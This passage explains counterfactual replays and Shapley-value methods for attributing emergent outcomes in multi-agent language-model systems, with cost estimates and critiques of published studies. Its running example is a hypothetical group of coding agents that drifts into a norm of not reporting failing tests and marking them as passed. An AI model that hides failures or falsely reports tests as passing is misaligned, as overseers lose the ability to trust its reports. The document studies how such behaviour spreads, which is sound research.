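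When nobody has saved the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer it by drawing random values that would have made the model write the logged text. Many sets of values fit the same text, so an investigator should draw several and report how often the outcome changes. Inferring the noise requires the model's token probabilities, which a log of the message board would not contain. It also recovers only the randomness in the agents' outputs. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), which works out what an edited prompt would have led to, models the agent and its environment together. For the coding group, that would mean also accounting for the randomness that made each test pass or fail.

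Tokens may also be the wrong level at which to hold luck fixed. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and Du (2025) argue that this is often so because a token's meaning depends on its context, and they propose reasoning about high-level features of an agent's actions instead. For example, an investigator could hold fixed the luck that affects whether agent 7 reports a failure, but let the wording of the report vary. This could give yet another answer for the same run.

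### Why reusing the seed is not enough

Reusing the original seed gives both runs the same random numbers for the same choices until the edit, though hardware can still cause small differences. After the edit, the same choices can easily get different random numbers.

The program takes the next number in the seed's sequence whenever it needs one. Suppose the coding agents share one generator and each token uses one number. If agent 4's original post has 30 tokens and its replacement has 20, the next agent's reply starts ten places earlier in the sequence. Every later choice then uses a number from a different place in the sequence than it did in the original run, including choices by agents that never read either post. Changing the turn order has a similar effect, because the numbers go to different agents.

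*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows how this can create a false effect in a simulated epidemic. The program decides whether person 1 catches a disease and, if so, draws another number for the incubation period. It then decides whether person 2 catches it. Vaccinating person 1 can remove the incubation draw, so person 2 gets a different number. That can change whether person 2 is infected, even though neither person's infection affects the other's in the model.

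Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

noise = g(seed, event).

The label might be "agent 5, round 7, token 3". Agent 5 then gets the same noise even if agent 4's post is shorter. But if agent 5 adds a word at the start of its reply, the rest of the reply shifts position and gets different noise. McNichols and colleagues also match noise by position, and they have to draw fresh noise once the new text is longer than the original.

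Changes in turn order raise a harder problem. Suppose agent 7 meets a failing test first in the original run, but agent 9 meets it first after the edit. Agent 9 gets its own random draw if the label names the agent, but gets agent 7's draw if the label names only the encounter with the test. Buffalo and colleagues discuss the same choice for a patient who sees a different health worker, and conclude that the modeller has to decide what counts as the same event.

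Independent seeds give correct averages, but matched noise can also make estimates of average effects more precise, because luck common to both runs cancels when the investigator subtracts one result from the other. If the noise matched perfectly and removing agent 4 never produced the norm in a run that would otherwise have lacked it, 40 pairs of replays would estimate the fall from 70% to 50% as precisely as about 115 pairs with independent seeds. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports a more than tenfold reduction in the number of runs needed for some disease models. The reduction may be much smaller for AI agents because their conversations diverge so readily.

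### Which claims need the counterfactual?

Fresh-seed replays are enough to support claims about how likely the norm was, or how far an edit changes that likelihood. They are also enough for deciding whether to filter out posts like agent 4's in future.

Blaming an agent for a particular episode requires knowing what would have happened in that very run. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where the patient must show that the injury would not have happened but for the doctor's error. The equivalent claim is that this group would have kept reporting failures if agent 4 had been absent.

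Averages can still limit the answer, even without an assumption about how luck carries over. Suppose the norm forms in 70 of 100 equally likely draws of luck from round 20 when agent 4 is present, and in 50 when it is absent. Then in at least 20 of those 70 draws, the norm would not have formed without agent 4. The most this could be true of is 50, because only 50 draws end without the norm when agent 4 is absent. So agent 4's presence made the difference in between 29% and 71% of the runs that ended in the norm. Under monotonicity, which here means that agent 4's presence never prevents the norm, the figure is the lower bound, 29%.

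| Chance of the norm before the edit | Chance after the edit | Share of norm runs that would have escaped it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0–43% |
| 70% | 50% | 29–71% |
| 70% | 10% | 86–100% |
| 98% | 98% | 0–2% |

The first row shows that an edit with no average effect could still have changed the outcome of many individual runs. The third row matches deleting both messages A and B in the earlier example. The effect there is large enough to support a strong claim without choosing a model of luck. In the last row, the norm was close to inevitable with or without the edit, so the edit could hardly ever have prevented it.

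These ranges are calculated as if the investigator knew the true probabilities, and estimating those from 40 replays per version would make the ranges wider. The ranges are also averages over all runs that end in the norm, and the log of the original run may contain details that distinguish it from the others. An investigator who wants to assign blame should report the range first, and give a single figure only with the assumption used to calculate it.

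## How can credit be divided among agents and messages?

Testing messages one at a time gives them too little credit when either of two would have been enough. In the earlier example, deleting messages A and B together lowered the norm's probability by 60 percentage points, but the effects of deleting each one alone add up to only 20, which leaves 40 points credited to neither. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation, divides all 60 points between the two messages.

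### The Shapley value

Shapley considered players who earn different amounts depending on which of them take part. In a study of a norm, the players might be messages, with the outcome probability in place of earnings. A coalition S is the set of messages that the investigator keeps in a given set of reruns, with stand-ins replacing the rest. Let v(S) be the outcome probability with that coalition. If there are n players in all, the share of player i is

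φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S plus i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the change in the outcome probability when i joins S. The first is a weight, which is easiest to understand through random orders. Suppose the investigator adds the players one at a time and notes how far the probability moves when i joins. The average of that movement over all possible orders is φ_i.

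Suppose the log also contains message C, in which agent 2 announces a release date. The probability of the norm is 0.10 with none of the three messages, 0.60 with only A or only B, and 0.70 with both A and B. Adding C to any of these combinations does not change the probability.

| Order of adding the messages | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
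| A, C, B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Removing one message at a time gives 0.10, 0.10 and 0.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties, known as its axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole change, here 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.
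- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player that never changes anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, each player's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the rule is unique only if one accepts every axiom. Someone who gives up symmetry, for instance, can divide the 0.60 differently.

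One-at-a-time tests can also assign too much total credit. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) built an artificial three-step process that goes wrong only if two particular steps both fail, as they did in the run under study. Each of the two fails again 30% of the time when redrawn, so redrawing both cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 9%, leaving 0.91 of credit to divide. Redrawing either one while holding the other at failure cuts the chance to 30%, so each step would get 0.70, for a total of 1.40. Shah's program estimated Shapley values of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps, close to the correct 0.455, 0.455 and 0.

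### Players, outcome and stand-in

Shapley values depend on the choice of players, the outcome the investigator scores, and what replaces a missing player.

The players can be whole agents. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose this for a team where one agent plans, another queries a database and a third interprets the results. To test a coalition, they would replay the log until the first turn of an agent outside it. From then on, the agents in the coalition would write new messages, while the others would do nothing or follow a fixed reference model. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave testing it to later work.

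An agent's share of the credit covers everything it did from that point, so the investigator cannot use it to identify which post mattered. If messages are the players instead, the investigator can identify the post but not the reader who acted on it. To find that reader, the investigator can treat each one-way channel between two agents as a player, and remove one by, for example, hiding agent 4's posts from agent 7 alone. Twelve agents have 132 such channels.

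The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the players. Suppose agent 10 pasted its checklist, message B, into the project's instructions as well as on the board, and either copy alone has the full effect. Counting the copies as one message gives A and the checklist 0.30 each. Counting them as two gives A 0.23 and each copy 0.18, so the checklist's total rises to 0.37 even though the group's history is the same. Kumar and colleagues derived this result for machine-learning models, where duplicating one input changes the shares of the others.

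A message can promote one habit and discourage another. Suppose message B's share is +0.45 for the habit of marking failing tests as passed and −0.15 for the habit of not running them. If a run can end in only one of these habits, additivity gives B a share of +0.30 for the broader outcome that the agents stop reporting failures in either way. An investigator who scored only the broader outcome would miss that B discouraged the second habit.

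So far, we have replaced A and B with silence. Shah's program instead has the same agent write a new message from the same state. Suppose that agent 7, asked again, makes the same point as A 80% of the time, while agent 10 never repeats B. The probability of the norm is then 0.50 with neither original message, 0.60 with A alone, 0.68 with B alone and 0.70 with both. A's share of the credit falls from 0.30 to 0.06, and B's from 0.30 to 0.14. Both sets of shares are correct, because they measure the messages against different replacements. A mattered a great deal compared with silence but hardly at all compared with what agent 7 would usually have posted, since the agent would probably have made a similar point anyway.

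### Dividing a simulated crash among the agents' actions

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to explain economic instability, market turmoil and polarised opinion in three simulations. None of these outcomes is a drifted norm.

| Simulation | Agents and average length | What agents decide | Stand-in action | Risk score |
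|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 agents, 34 steps | Whether to work, how much to spend | Work and spend 80% | Volatility of inflation |
| Stock market | 10 agents, 27 steps | Which of ten indices to trade | Hold | Volatility of market returns |
| Social network | 20 agents, 21 steps | Whether to post, like or dislike | Do nothing | Variance of agents' beliefs |

Tang and colleagues ran each simulation with five models and analysed five runs per model in which an extreme event occurred, as defined by a risk level that experts set. They treated every action by every agent at every step as a player, so a typical run had about 270 to 410 players. In each rerun, some actions repeated exactly as logged, safe actions chosen by experts replaced the others, and the simulation recalculated prices or beliefs. The scores, averaged over 1,000 random orders, divide up the final level of risk rather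 than the probability of a crisis.

#### When, who and what

Tang and colleagues dated the origin of a crisis by adding up the scores step by step until they passed 90% of the crisis threshold, then measuring how much of the run remained. In the economy, 46% to 79% of the run remained, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 22% in the market and less than 2% in the social network. Economic crises therefore grew out of much earlier actions, while polarisation followed almost at once. These dates differ from those that control replays give, because an early action can account for much of the eventual risk even if the agents were still likely to avoid a crisis at the time.

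To measure how unevenly responsibility for the events was spread, the study computed a Gini coefficient from the absolute values of the agents' total scores. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.61, and Tang and colleagues conclude too strongly from this that a small subset of agents is typically responsible. The coefficient would be 0.4 if six agents out of ten shared all the credit equally, and would average slightly under 0.4 if each agent's score were drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The economy's figures, 0.46 to 0.61, are clearly higher than that, but the social network's, 0.33 to 0.40, are not.

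The same check applies to the finding that agents tend to raise or lower risk together. The study's measure is 1 when all the agents push in the same direction in a given step and 0 when their scores cancel out. Ten agents acting independently would average about 0.3, and twenty about 0.2, so the market's figures of 0.25 to 0.35 are about what chance would produce. The figures were higher in the economy (0.37 to 0.60) and the social network (0.42 to 0.73), so the agents there moved together.

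Agents with larger total scores also had scores that varied more from step to step, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.85 in the economy and the market. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because doubling all of an agent's scores doubles both their total and their spread.

A few kinds of behaviour, such as trading in particular indices, accounted for much of the risk (Gini coefficients of 0.51 to 0.75). Because the study adds up the scores of all instances of a behaviour, a common behaviour can have a large total even if each instance contributes little.

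#### Did the scores identify the right actions?

Tang and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the ten highest-scoring actions in a run with safe ones. In the market simulation, this lowered the risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the model. Replacing ten random actions had effects ranging from a 5% increase to an 8% decrease. The Shapley scores outperformed every other method on this test in 14 of the 15 combinations of simulation and model.

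There was one exception: in the economy with Qwen-Plus agents, replacing only the three highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32%. A Shapley value averages an action's effect over coalitions in which, on average, half the other actions have been replaced with safe ones, so it doesn't necessarily predict the effect of changing three actions and leaving hundreds as they were.

The test also has the same limitation as the scores, which is that no agent makes a decision during a rerun. Every action is either copied from the log or replaced with a safe substitute. An action gets credit for moving prices or for shifting beliefs that the simulation calculates, but not for persuading another agent to act differently. Norms spread mainly through such persuasion, so the same method applied to the coding group would miss most of the influence that matters.

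### Dividing an effect among the agents who respond

Triantafyllou and colleagues do count agents' responses, and divide the effect of one changed action among the agents who react to it. Their example is the simulated patient from the previous section, who was treated for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10.

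They first separate two routes from the override to the outcome. If the patient still received the original treatment at step 10, but the AI and the clinician then acted as they would have after an override, the chance of success would rise by about 37 percentage points. The other 45 points come from the override's effect on the patient's condition.

They then use the Shapley value to divide the 37 points between the AI and the clinician. Agents in the coalition act as they would have after the override, and the rest repeat their original actions. The AI's later responses account for about 27% of the whole effect and the clinician's for about 19%. The remaining 54% passes through the patient's condition.

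Measuring each agent's effect separately would not have given shares that add up to their joint effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments and found that the sum of the AI's and the clinician's separate effects could differ from their joint effect by as much as 95%.

Their second experiment shows that the method can miss influence that passes through messages. A language model, the planner, instructed two programs, the carriers, that moved objects across a grid. When the researchers made one carrier pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner told it to deliver to a different place. Yet the method gave all the credit to the carrier and none to the planner. It fixes each carrier's moves either as they were or as they would have been after the change of object, so a new instruction cannot affect them.

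A coding agent that persuaded others to mark failing tests as passed, but never handled a test itself, would also get no credit. To credit its influence, an investigator could have the other agents generate new responses and vary which of them see the edited post. Credit would then be divided among exchanges between agents, although an agent that saw the post could still pass its message on to agents that had not.

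### Assigning credit over time

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues divide credit among one agent's successive actions to train that agent. For each coalition, their program replaces some of the logged actions with draws from a baseline policy, a rule for choosing stand-in actions. At the other steps, it keeps the logged action unless the agent's situation has changed. It treats the environment's responses the same way. A simulated path can therefore leave the log at step 2, return to it by chance at step 4 and reuse the logged action there.

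They illustrate the method with a choice between skill and luck. An agent's first action puts it on one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action decides whether it earns a reward, while on the luck branch a coin toss decides. The method gives no credit to the last action on the luck branch, even when the agent earns the reward. It also gives the first action more credit for leading to the skill branch than for leading to the luck branch.

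The choice of baseline policy matters as much here as the choice of stand-in did for messages A and B. In one test, an agent took 13 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline was random actions, all 13 steps got nearly equal credit, tapering off after the agent opened the door. A second baseline walked towards the goal but ignored walls. The steps after the door then got almost no credit, because this baseline would have taken them too. The credit was split equally among picking up the key, opening the door and the earlier moves that the baseline could not make.

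Reusing logged actions works in a small grid because the agent can return to exactly the same square, but a conversation almost never returns to identical text. If one post on the coding group's board changed, the program would have to resample nearly every later message and could seldom go back to using the logged ones.

### Should later messages stay as they were?

Suppose agent 3 answers message A with "Agreed, I'll stop reporting these." If the investigator deletes A but forces agent 3 to repeat its reply, the other agents see it agreeing with a message nobody wrote. The probability of the norm in that rerun measures how agents react to a conversation that would never occur. Kumar and colleagues raise the same objection to Shapley explanations of machine-learning models, which often test a model on impossible combinations of inputs. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that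 discriminated illegally on realistic data but looked fair in such explanations because the models behaved differently on unrealistic inputs.

Tang and colleagues, like Shah, force kept actions to repeat. This does less harm in a market, where selling shares makes sense whatever others did earlier, than on a message board, where replies depend on earlier messages.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, avoid the problem by fixing only what came before the message under study. They have the same agent write several alternatives, let all the later agents respond afresh to each, and compare the average results. They also prove that putting a blank message in an agent's place measures the value of the agent's presence rather than the value of its message, and that more reruns will not remove the difference between the two. But their method works on one message at a time,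 so it would again find that A made little difference if B were still on the board.

Combining coalitions with fresh responses can also give credit to an irrelevant message. Suppose agent 5 posts "Good morning", which has no influence on the checklist or the norm, and agent 10 then posts the checklist. The chance of the norm is 0.10 before the checklist and 0.70 after it. If replacing the greeting means redrawing everything after it, the original checklist survives only in reruns that keep both messages. The Shapley value then gives each message 0.30, so the greeting gets half the credit. Shah describes the same problem in one-at-a-time tests, where redrawing an irrelevant early step also redraws the decisive one. His remedy is to look for the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome.

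Kumar and colleagues discuss another remedy, proposed by Frye and colleagues, which averages only over orders in which causes join the coalition before their effects. Agent 3's reply could then never appear without message A. If every message may depend on all earlier ones, only the chronological order remains. A coalition is then the log up to some point with everything later redrawn, which is an ordinary control replay. Each message's share is the change in outcome probability from just before it to just after it, so the greeting gets 0 and the checklist gets 0.60.

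Chronological order gives up symmetry, though. If agent 7 posted A a second before agent 10 posted B, A would get 0.50 and B 0.10, and the shares would swap if agent 10 had posted first. Frye's rule suits a message and its reply, but averaging over both orders makes more sense for messages written independently.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to any reruns, because each edit changes the later conversation and the same agents can produce different results in a different order. They compute a Shapley value from the original log by tracing which earlier statements the final output drew on. In one of their examples, an agent finds the key evidence, another rewrites it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original evidence. The finder and the writer each get half the credit, and the rewriter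 gets none.

This method shows who supplied the content of an answer, but a log doesn't record what the agents would have written otherwise. Jiang and colleagues found that some agents contributed little content but could ruin the result when the researchers corrupted their messages. For the coding group, the method could trace the phrase "known noise" from agent 4 to the others, but it could not show whether the others would have stopped reporting failures without the phrase.

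### What equal shares can hide

Even with natural reruns, Shapley values compress a whole set of probabilities into one number per player. Messages A and B can each get 0.30 in three very different groups:

| How the messages combine | Norm with neither | With one | With both | Each message's share | Fall after deleting one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
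| Their effects add up | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.60 |

Someone trying to prevent the norm needs to know which group this is. Where both messages are needed, filtering out either one is enough. Where either is nearly enough, filtering out one achieves little. The interaction in the last column separates the cases:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

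The interaction between two messages is negative when they can substitute for each other and positive when they depend on each other. With only two messages, an investigator already has the four probabilities and can publish them. With more, publishing the interactions for the pairs with the largest shares of credit would at least warn readers about substitutes.

When Shapley values are used to reward agents, an agent that duplicates another's work can still receive substantial credit, because the Shapley value also counts coalitions in which the original is missing. Suppose two identical messages each raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.70, and having both adds nothing more. Each message gets 0.30, so the copy takes half of the credit the original would have received alone. Yang and colleagues argue that a duplicating agent will receive almost nothing, but that describes what the duplicate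 adds when the original is already there, not its Shapley value.

### Credit, blame and likelihood

An agent can get a large share of the credit for a bad outcome without being to blame for it. Message A may have been true and useful, since a nightly job could catch intermittent failures, and agent 7 may have had no reason to expect that others would stop reporting them. Methods for assigning blame usually also take into account what an agent could have foreseen. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that their division of effects could help with this. If the clinician could predict how treatment would affect the patient but not how the AI would respond, they would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. The remaining 26.5% is the part of the effect that passes through the AI's responses. The figure depends on a judgment about what the clinician could have known,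 and that judgment can't be made by replaying the run.

The shares also don't measure how likely the norm was. By the efficiency property, they add up to the norm's probability with all the players minus its probability with none. Two shares of 0.30 could therefore come from a rise from 0.10 to 0.70 or from 0.39 to 0.99. If the probability rose from 0.95 without either message to 0.99 with both, two interchangeable messages would get 0.02 each. In all three cases, each message would get 50% of the credit, although in the last case the norm was close to inevitable whatever agents 7 and 10 had posted. Investigators should therefore report the two probabilities alongside the shares.

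## What does attribution cost, and what do the shortcuts give up?

Dividing the credit between messages A and B required four probabilities, one for each combination of messages kept. Estimating each probability from 40 replays takes 160 runs in total. Each additional message doubles the number of combinations, and the log holds 480 messages if each of the twelve coding agents posts one per round.

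### Counting the reruns

If each agent's turn costs one cent in model use, a full run of 40 rounds costs $4.80.

| What the investigator estimates | Runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome probability at four checkpoints, 40 replays each | 160 | $480 |
| Shares for 12 agents, from every coalition, 40 runs each | 163,840 | $790,000 |
| Shares for 480 messages, from 1,000 random orderings | 480,000 | $2.3 million |
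| Shares for 480 messages, from every coalition | more than 2^480 | impossible |

The first row takes less compute than 160 full runs because replays from rounds 10, 20 and 30 have fewer rounds left. Twelve agents can form 2^12 = 4,096 coalitions, so the second row takes a lot of compute but is possible. No computer could work through 2^480 coalitions, a number with 145 digits.

### Sampling random orderings

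A message's Shapley value is an average over every possible order of adding the messages, so investigators usually estimate it from a random sample of orders. For each order, the investigator replaces all 480 logged messages with stand-ins, then restores them one at a time. After each restoration, the investigator runs the group once, with the agents deciding afresh what to do about each failing test, and records whether the norm forms. The restored message is credited with the change in outcome from the previous run, which is 1, 0 or −1. The message's estimated Shapley value is the average of its changes across many random orders.

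A single run is a noisy measure of a probability. If adding a message has little effect, and the norm forms with probability p either way, the standard error after M orderings is about

√(2p(1 − p)/M).

At p = 0.5, 1,000 orderings give a standard error of about 0.02, which is easily small enough to detect message A's share of 0.30. But if all 480 messages contribute equally and together raise the norm's probability by 0.6, each has a share of only 0.00125, and the standard error is about 18 times as large. Reducing the error to the size of the share would take 320,000 orderings, or about 154 million runs. Distinguishing the share from zero at the usual 95% level would take about four times as many.

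The number of runs rises so steeply because spreading the same effect over twice as many messages halves each message's share. Detecting a share half as large takes four times as many orderings, and each ordering has twice as many runs, so the total number of runs is eight times as large. A norm with no single origin is therefore the hardest case, and it is also what we would expect from sampling drift.

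Adding up the noisy scores still leaves too much error. In the evenly spread case, agent 4's 40 messages have a combined share of 0.05, but after 1,000 orderings the error on their sum would be about 0.14.

### What published studies spent

Tests on small simulations can make random orderings look more accurate than they are. Tang and colleagues checked the method on reduced versions of their simulated economy and stock market. Four agents acting over five steps give 20 actions and about a million coalitions, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly. The team used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values are proportional, to compare the estimates with the exact values. The ranges below cover five models, with ten runs for each.

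| Random orderings | Economy | Stock market |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.931–0.976 | 0.663–0.969 |
| 100 | 0.972–0.986 | 0.950–0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.991–0.997 | 0.995–0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.995–0.999 | 0.999–1.000 |

The full simulations used 1,000 orderings, and their hundreds of actions make them too large for an exact check. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest scores. Suppose one action has a score of 0.5 and nineteen others have 0.01 each. An estimate that scores the first correctly and the rest at zero would have a similarity of 0.996, although it misses more than a quarter of the total. These results therefore suggest that the estimates can identify a few dominant actions, but not that they can explain a norm produced by many small contributions.

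Tang and colleagues could do so many reruns because the agents made no new decisions in them, so the reruns needed no calls to a language model. At 1,000 orderings, a typical crisis took about 270,000 to 410,000 reruns, and the 75 crises they analysed took roughly 25 million. Running the coding group that many times would cost more than $100 million at the prices above.

Ferguson and Lalejini also worked without language models. They ran 100 replays from every generation of three populations, about 36,700 in total. These replays simulated roughly 24 times as many generations as the original 1,000 populations, and produced only estimates of the outcome probability over time, with no division of credit. Ferguson and Lalejini warn that replays are probably impractical for systems in which even one run takes substantial computing.

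Populations of language-model agents are much closer to that limit. Alisch and colleagues used 32 H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors) to run their ten worlds of fifty agents for about 70 hours each. Replaying one such world 40 times from each of four evenly spaced checkpoints would take as much computing as running 100 full worlds, ten times as many as they ran. Estimating the fifty agents' Shapley values from 1,000 orderings would require running 50,000 worlds.

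### Grouping messages

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to have fewer players. If the investigator treats each coding agent's 40 messages as a single player, 1,000 orderings take 12,000 runs instead of 480,000. Dividing the 0.6 evenly then gives each agent 0.05, more than twice the standard error.

Even with only twelve players, sampling random orderings gives more precise estimates than testing every coalition with the same 163,840 runs. The standard error is about 0.006 per agent, compared with up to 0.014 when every coalition is tested. This is because the Shapley value gives a lot of weight to the few coalitions that contain almost nobody or almost everybody, and testing every coalition leaves only 40 runs for each of these.

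Grouping messages hides their individual effects. An agent might get a share near zero because it never influenced anyone, or because one of its messages encouraged the norm and another discouraged it. The investigator could instead group messages by content, such as all those that give a reason for passing a failing test. That group would include both A and B and receive their combined share of 0.60, but this total would not show that either message was nearly enough on its own. Someone also has to decide which messages belong in the group, and should do so before seeing any reruns.

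### Replaying only the decisive rounds

Control replays can narrow down the messages worth testing. Suppose they show that the norm's probability rose by 0.48 in round 17, and that replacing all twelve of that round's messages would undo the rise. With only those messages as players, an even share of the rise is 0.04 per message. Reducing the standard error to the size of an even share would take about 310 orderings, or 3,750 runs, compared with 154 million runs for the whole log. Each run is also shorter, because it starts at round 17.

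This shortcut keeps everything before round 17 fixed. Agent 4's post from round 6 is therefore present in every rerun and gets no share of the credit, even if the messages in round 17 would have had no effect without it. The result divides the credit for the jump, given the group's history up to then, not the credit for the norm as a whole. The shortcut also has the weaknesses of the search for a jump, which can miss a brief rise and finds no short window if the probability rose gradually.

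### Sharing the history before an edit

Control and edited replays can share the same model replies up to the first edited message. The 4,335 Werewolf replays in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* did this, which saved money and removed some of the random differences between the two kinds of replay. The researchers decided against rewriting the messages of all but one player because the edits would have started so early that the replays could share very little, making the results noisier and the experiment more expensive.

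The same limit affects Shapley estimates. If the investigator edits one message in round 30 of the coding group's run, the replays can share the first 29 rounds, or 73% of the run. An edit in round 6 leaves only five rounds to share. The random orderings used for Shapley estimates replace messages throughout the log, and on average the first one replaced is about the sixth of the 480. Only about 1% of the run comes before it, so caching barely reduces the computation needed to divide credit among messages.

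If the investigator generates a new five-round opening and reuses it in 40 replays, those replays estimate only the chance of the norm after that opening. Treating them as 40 independent runs from round 0 would make the estimate of p(0) look far more precise than it is, because all 40 share the same chance events in the first five rounds.

### Predicting which messages matter

Another option is to choose which messages to test with a program like the one in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*. The program was trained on 163,815 logged events, including messages, tool calls and changes to memory. It scores each event on 13 features, such as how central the event is in the flow of messages and how new its content is. It takes milliseconds and makes no model calls.

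The researchers compared its top five choices in each log with the five events that had the largest effects when removed:

| How the five events were chosen | Share of the most important events found |
|---|---|
| The last five in the log | 29% |
| At random | 45% |
| Most central in the flow of messages | 65% |
| Simple weighted score of the features | 73% |
| About 12 trial replays per log | 91% |
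| Trained decision trees, on unfamiliar types of log | 93% |

The last row comes from a separate round of testing, so the small gap between it and the trial replays means little. Trained trees do much better than a weighted score because the useful clues differ between kinds of log. On one set of programming tasks, the weighted score found none of the important events and the trees found all of them.

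Random choices already found 45%, which makes the trained program's 93% less impressive. Five random picks can do that well only if many of the logs have about a dozen candidates. Among the coding group's 480 messages, five random picks would find about 1% of the five most important ones, and nobody has shown how well the trained program would do on such a log. The program also needs training examples, so someone must first replay similar runs.

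A more serious problem for norms is that the program learned from a procedure that removes one event at a time. Removing message A or message B alone has little effect, so the program would probably rank both low, and the investigator might then never test them together. The program may still help the investigator choose what to test first, but a low score is a poor reason to rule a message out.

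### Dividing credit without any reruns

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns altogether by using the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with a continuum of tiny players. Instead of adding players one at a time, the calculation fades them all in together. Let z_i be a number describing agent i, such as how much it posts, let z⁰ be a baseline, usually zero, and let f be a formula that turns all the agents' numbers into the outcome. Agent i's credit is

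φ_i = (z_i − z⁰) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂z_i) dτ.

The derivative ∂f/∂z_i is the rate at which the outcome changes as agent i's number rises. The integral averages this rate as τ goes from 0, where every agent is at the baseline, to 1, where every agent has its actual value.

Messages A and B make a small example. Let x and y be the levels of the two messages, from 0 for absent to 1 for present. This formula gives the four probabilities from the replays:

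f(x, y) = 0.10 + 0.50x + 0.50y − 0.40xy.

When both messages are at level τ, raising A's level increases the outcome at a rate of 0.50 − 0.40τ. This rate averages 0.30 from τ = 0 to τ = 1, which equals A's Shapley value. The two methods can disagree for more complicated formulas. But writing this formula required first running the replays that supplied its four probabilities.

The method therefore saves reruns only if a formula for the outcome already exists. The formula also has to be smooth, and whether a norm forms is a yes-or-no outcome. An investigator could fit a smooth approximation to some replay results, but the method would then assign credit based on the approximation, including its errors.

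The researchers applied the method to 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. They had a formula for the outcome because they defined it themselves, as a measure of how much attention a topic received. Their main formula multiplies the average user's followers, posts on the topic and replies received, all on a logarithmic scale, then takes the logarithm of 1 plus the product. Calculating the credit for a million users took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for ordinary Shapley values estimated from 1,000 samples.

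In this formula, a user's share of the credit is the average of three fractions: the user's share of all followers, of all posts on the topic and of all replies, on the same logarithmic scale. A user who never mentioned the topic still gets credit for having followers. The formula leaves out what other people would have posted if the user had been absent. The researchers therefore say that an agent "drove" an outcome as shorthand for its large share of the credit, "not a claim of counterfactual causation".

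The choice of formula also affects how credit is divided. For one technology topic, the 1% of users with the most followers received 3.7% of the credit under the main formula, but their share ranged from 2.1% to 9.7% across the four formulas tested.

The researchers also tested the method on simulations with language-model agents. In an economy of ten agents, they replaced the actions of the five with the most credit under the Aumann–Shapley value, which lowered the measured risk by 76%, compared with 40% for five random agents. But a much simpler method, choosing agents by removing them one at a time, also lowered the risk by 76%, so this test gives no reason to prefer the Aumann–Shapley value.

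### Studying only part of the population

Analysing a small panel also saves money. To see how the choice of panel affects the result, the researchers compared random panels with panels drawn from the most visible 5% of Bluesky users, as a study of prominent accounts might do. The table gives the share of credit that went to the tenth of all Bluesky users with the most followers, for the same technology topic and the main formula.

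| Users analysed | Panel of visible users | Random panel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 48% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 24% |
| All 1,671,587 | 24% | 24% |

A panel of 100 visible users overestimated the credit of highly followed users by a factor of two, and enlarging the panel did not help until it was so large that it had to include many less visible users. Random panels of 100 underestimated that credit because they usually missed the few prominent users who have much of the total. Random panels of 1,000 were close to correct on average, but individual panels varied considerably.

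Much of the doubling occurred because about 20 of the 100 visible users were among the 1% with the most followers, so that group was bound to receive more of the panel's credit. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of panel explains most of the difference, and that their criticism applies to biased panels, not to small samples in general.

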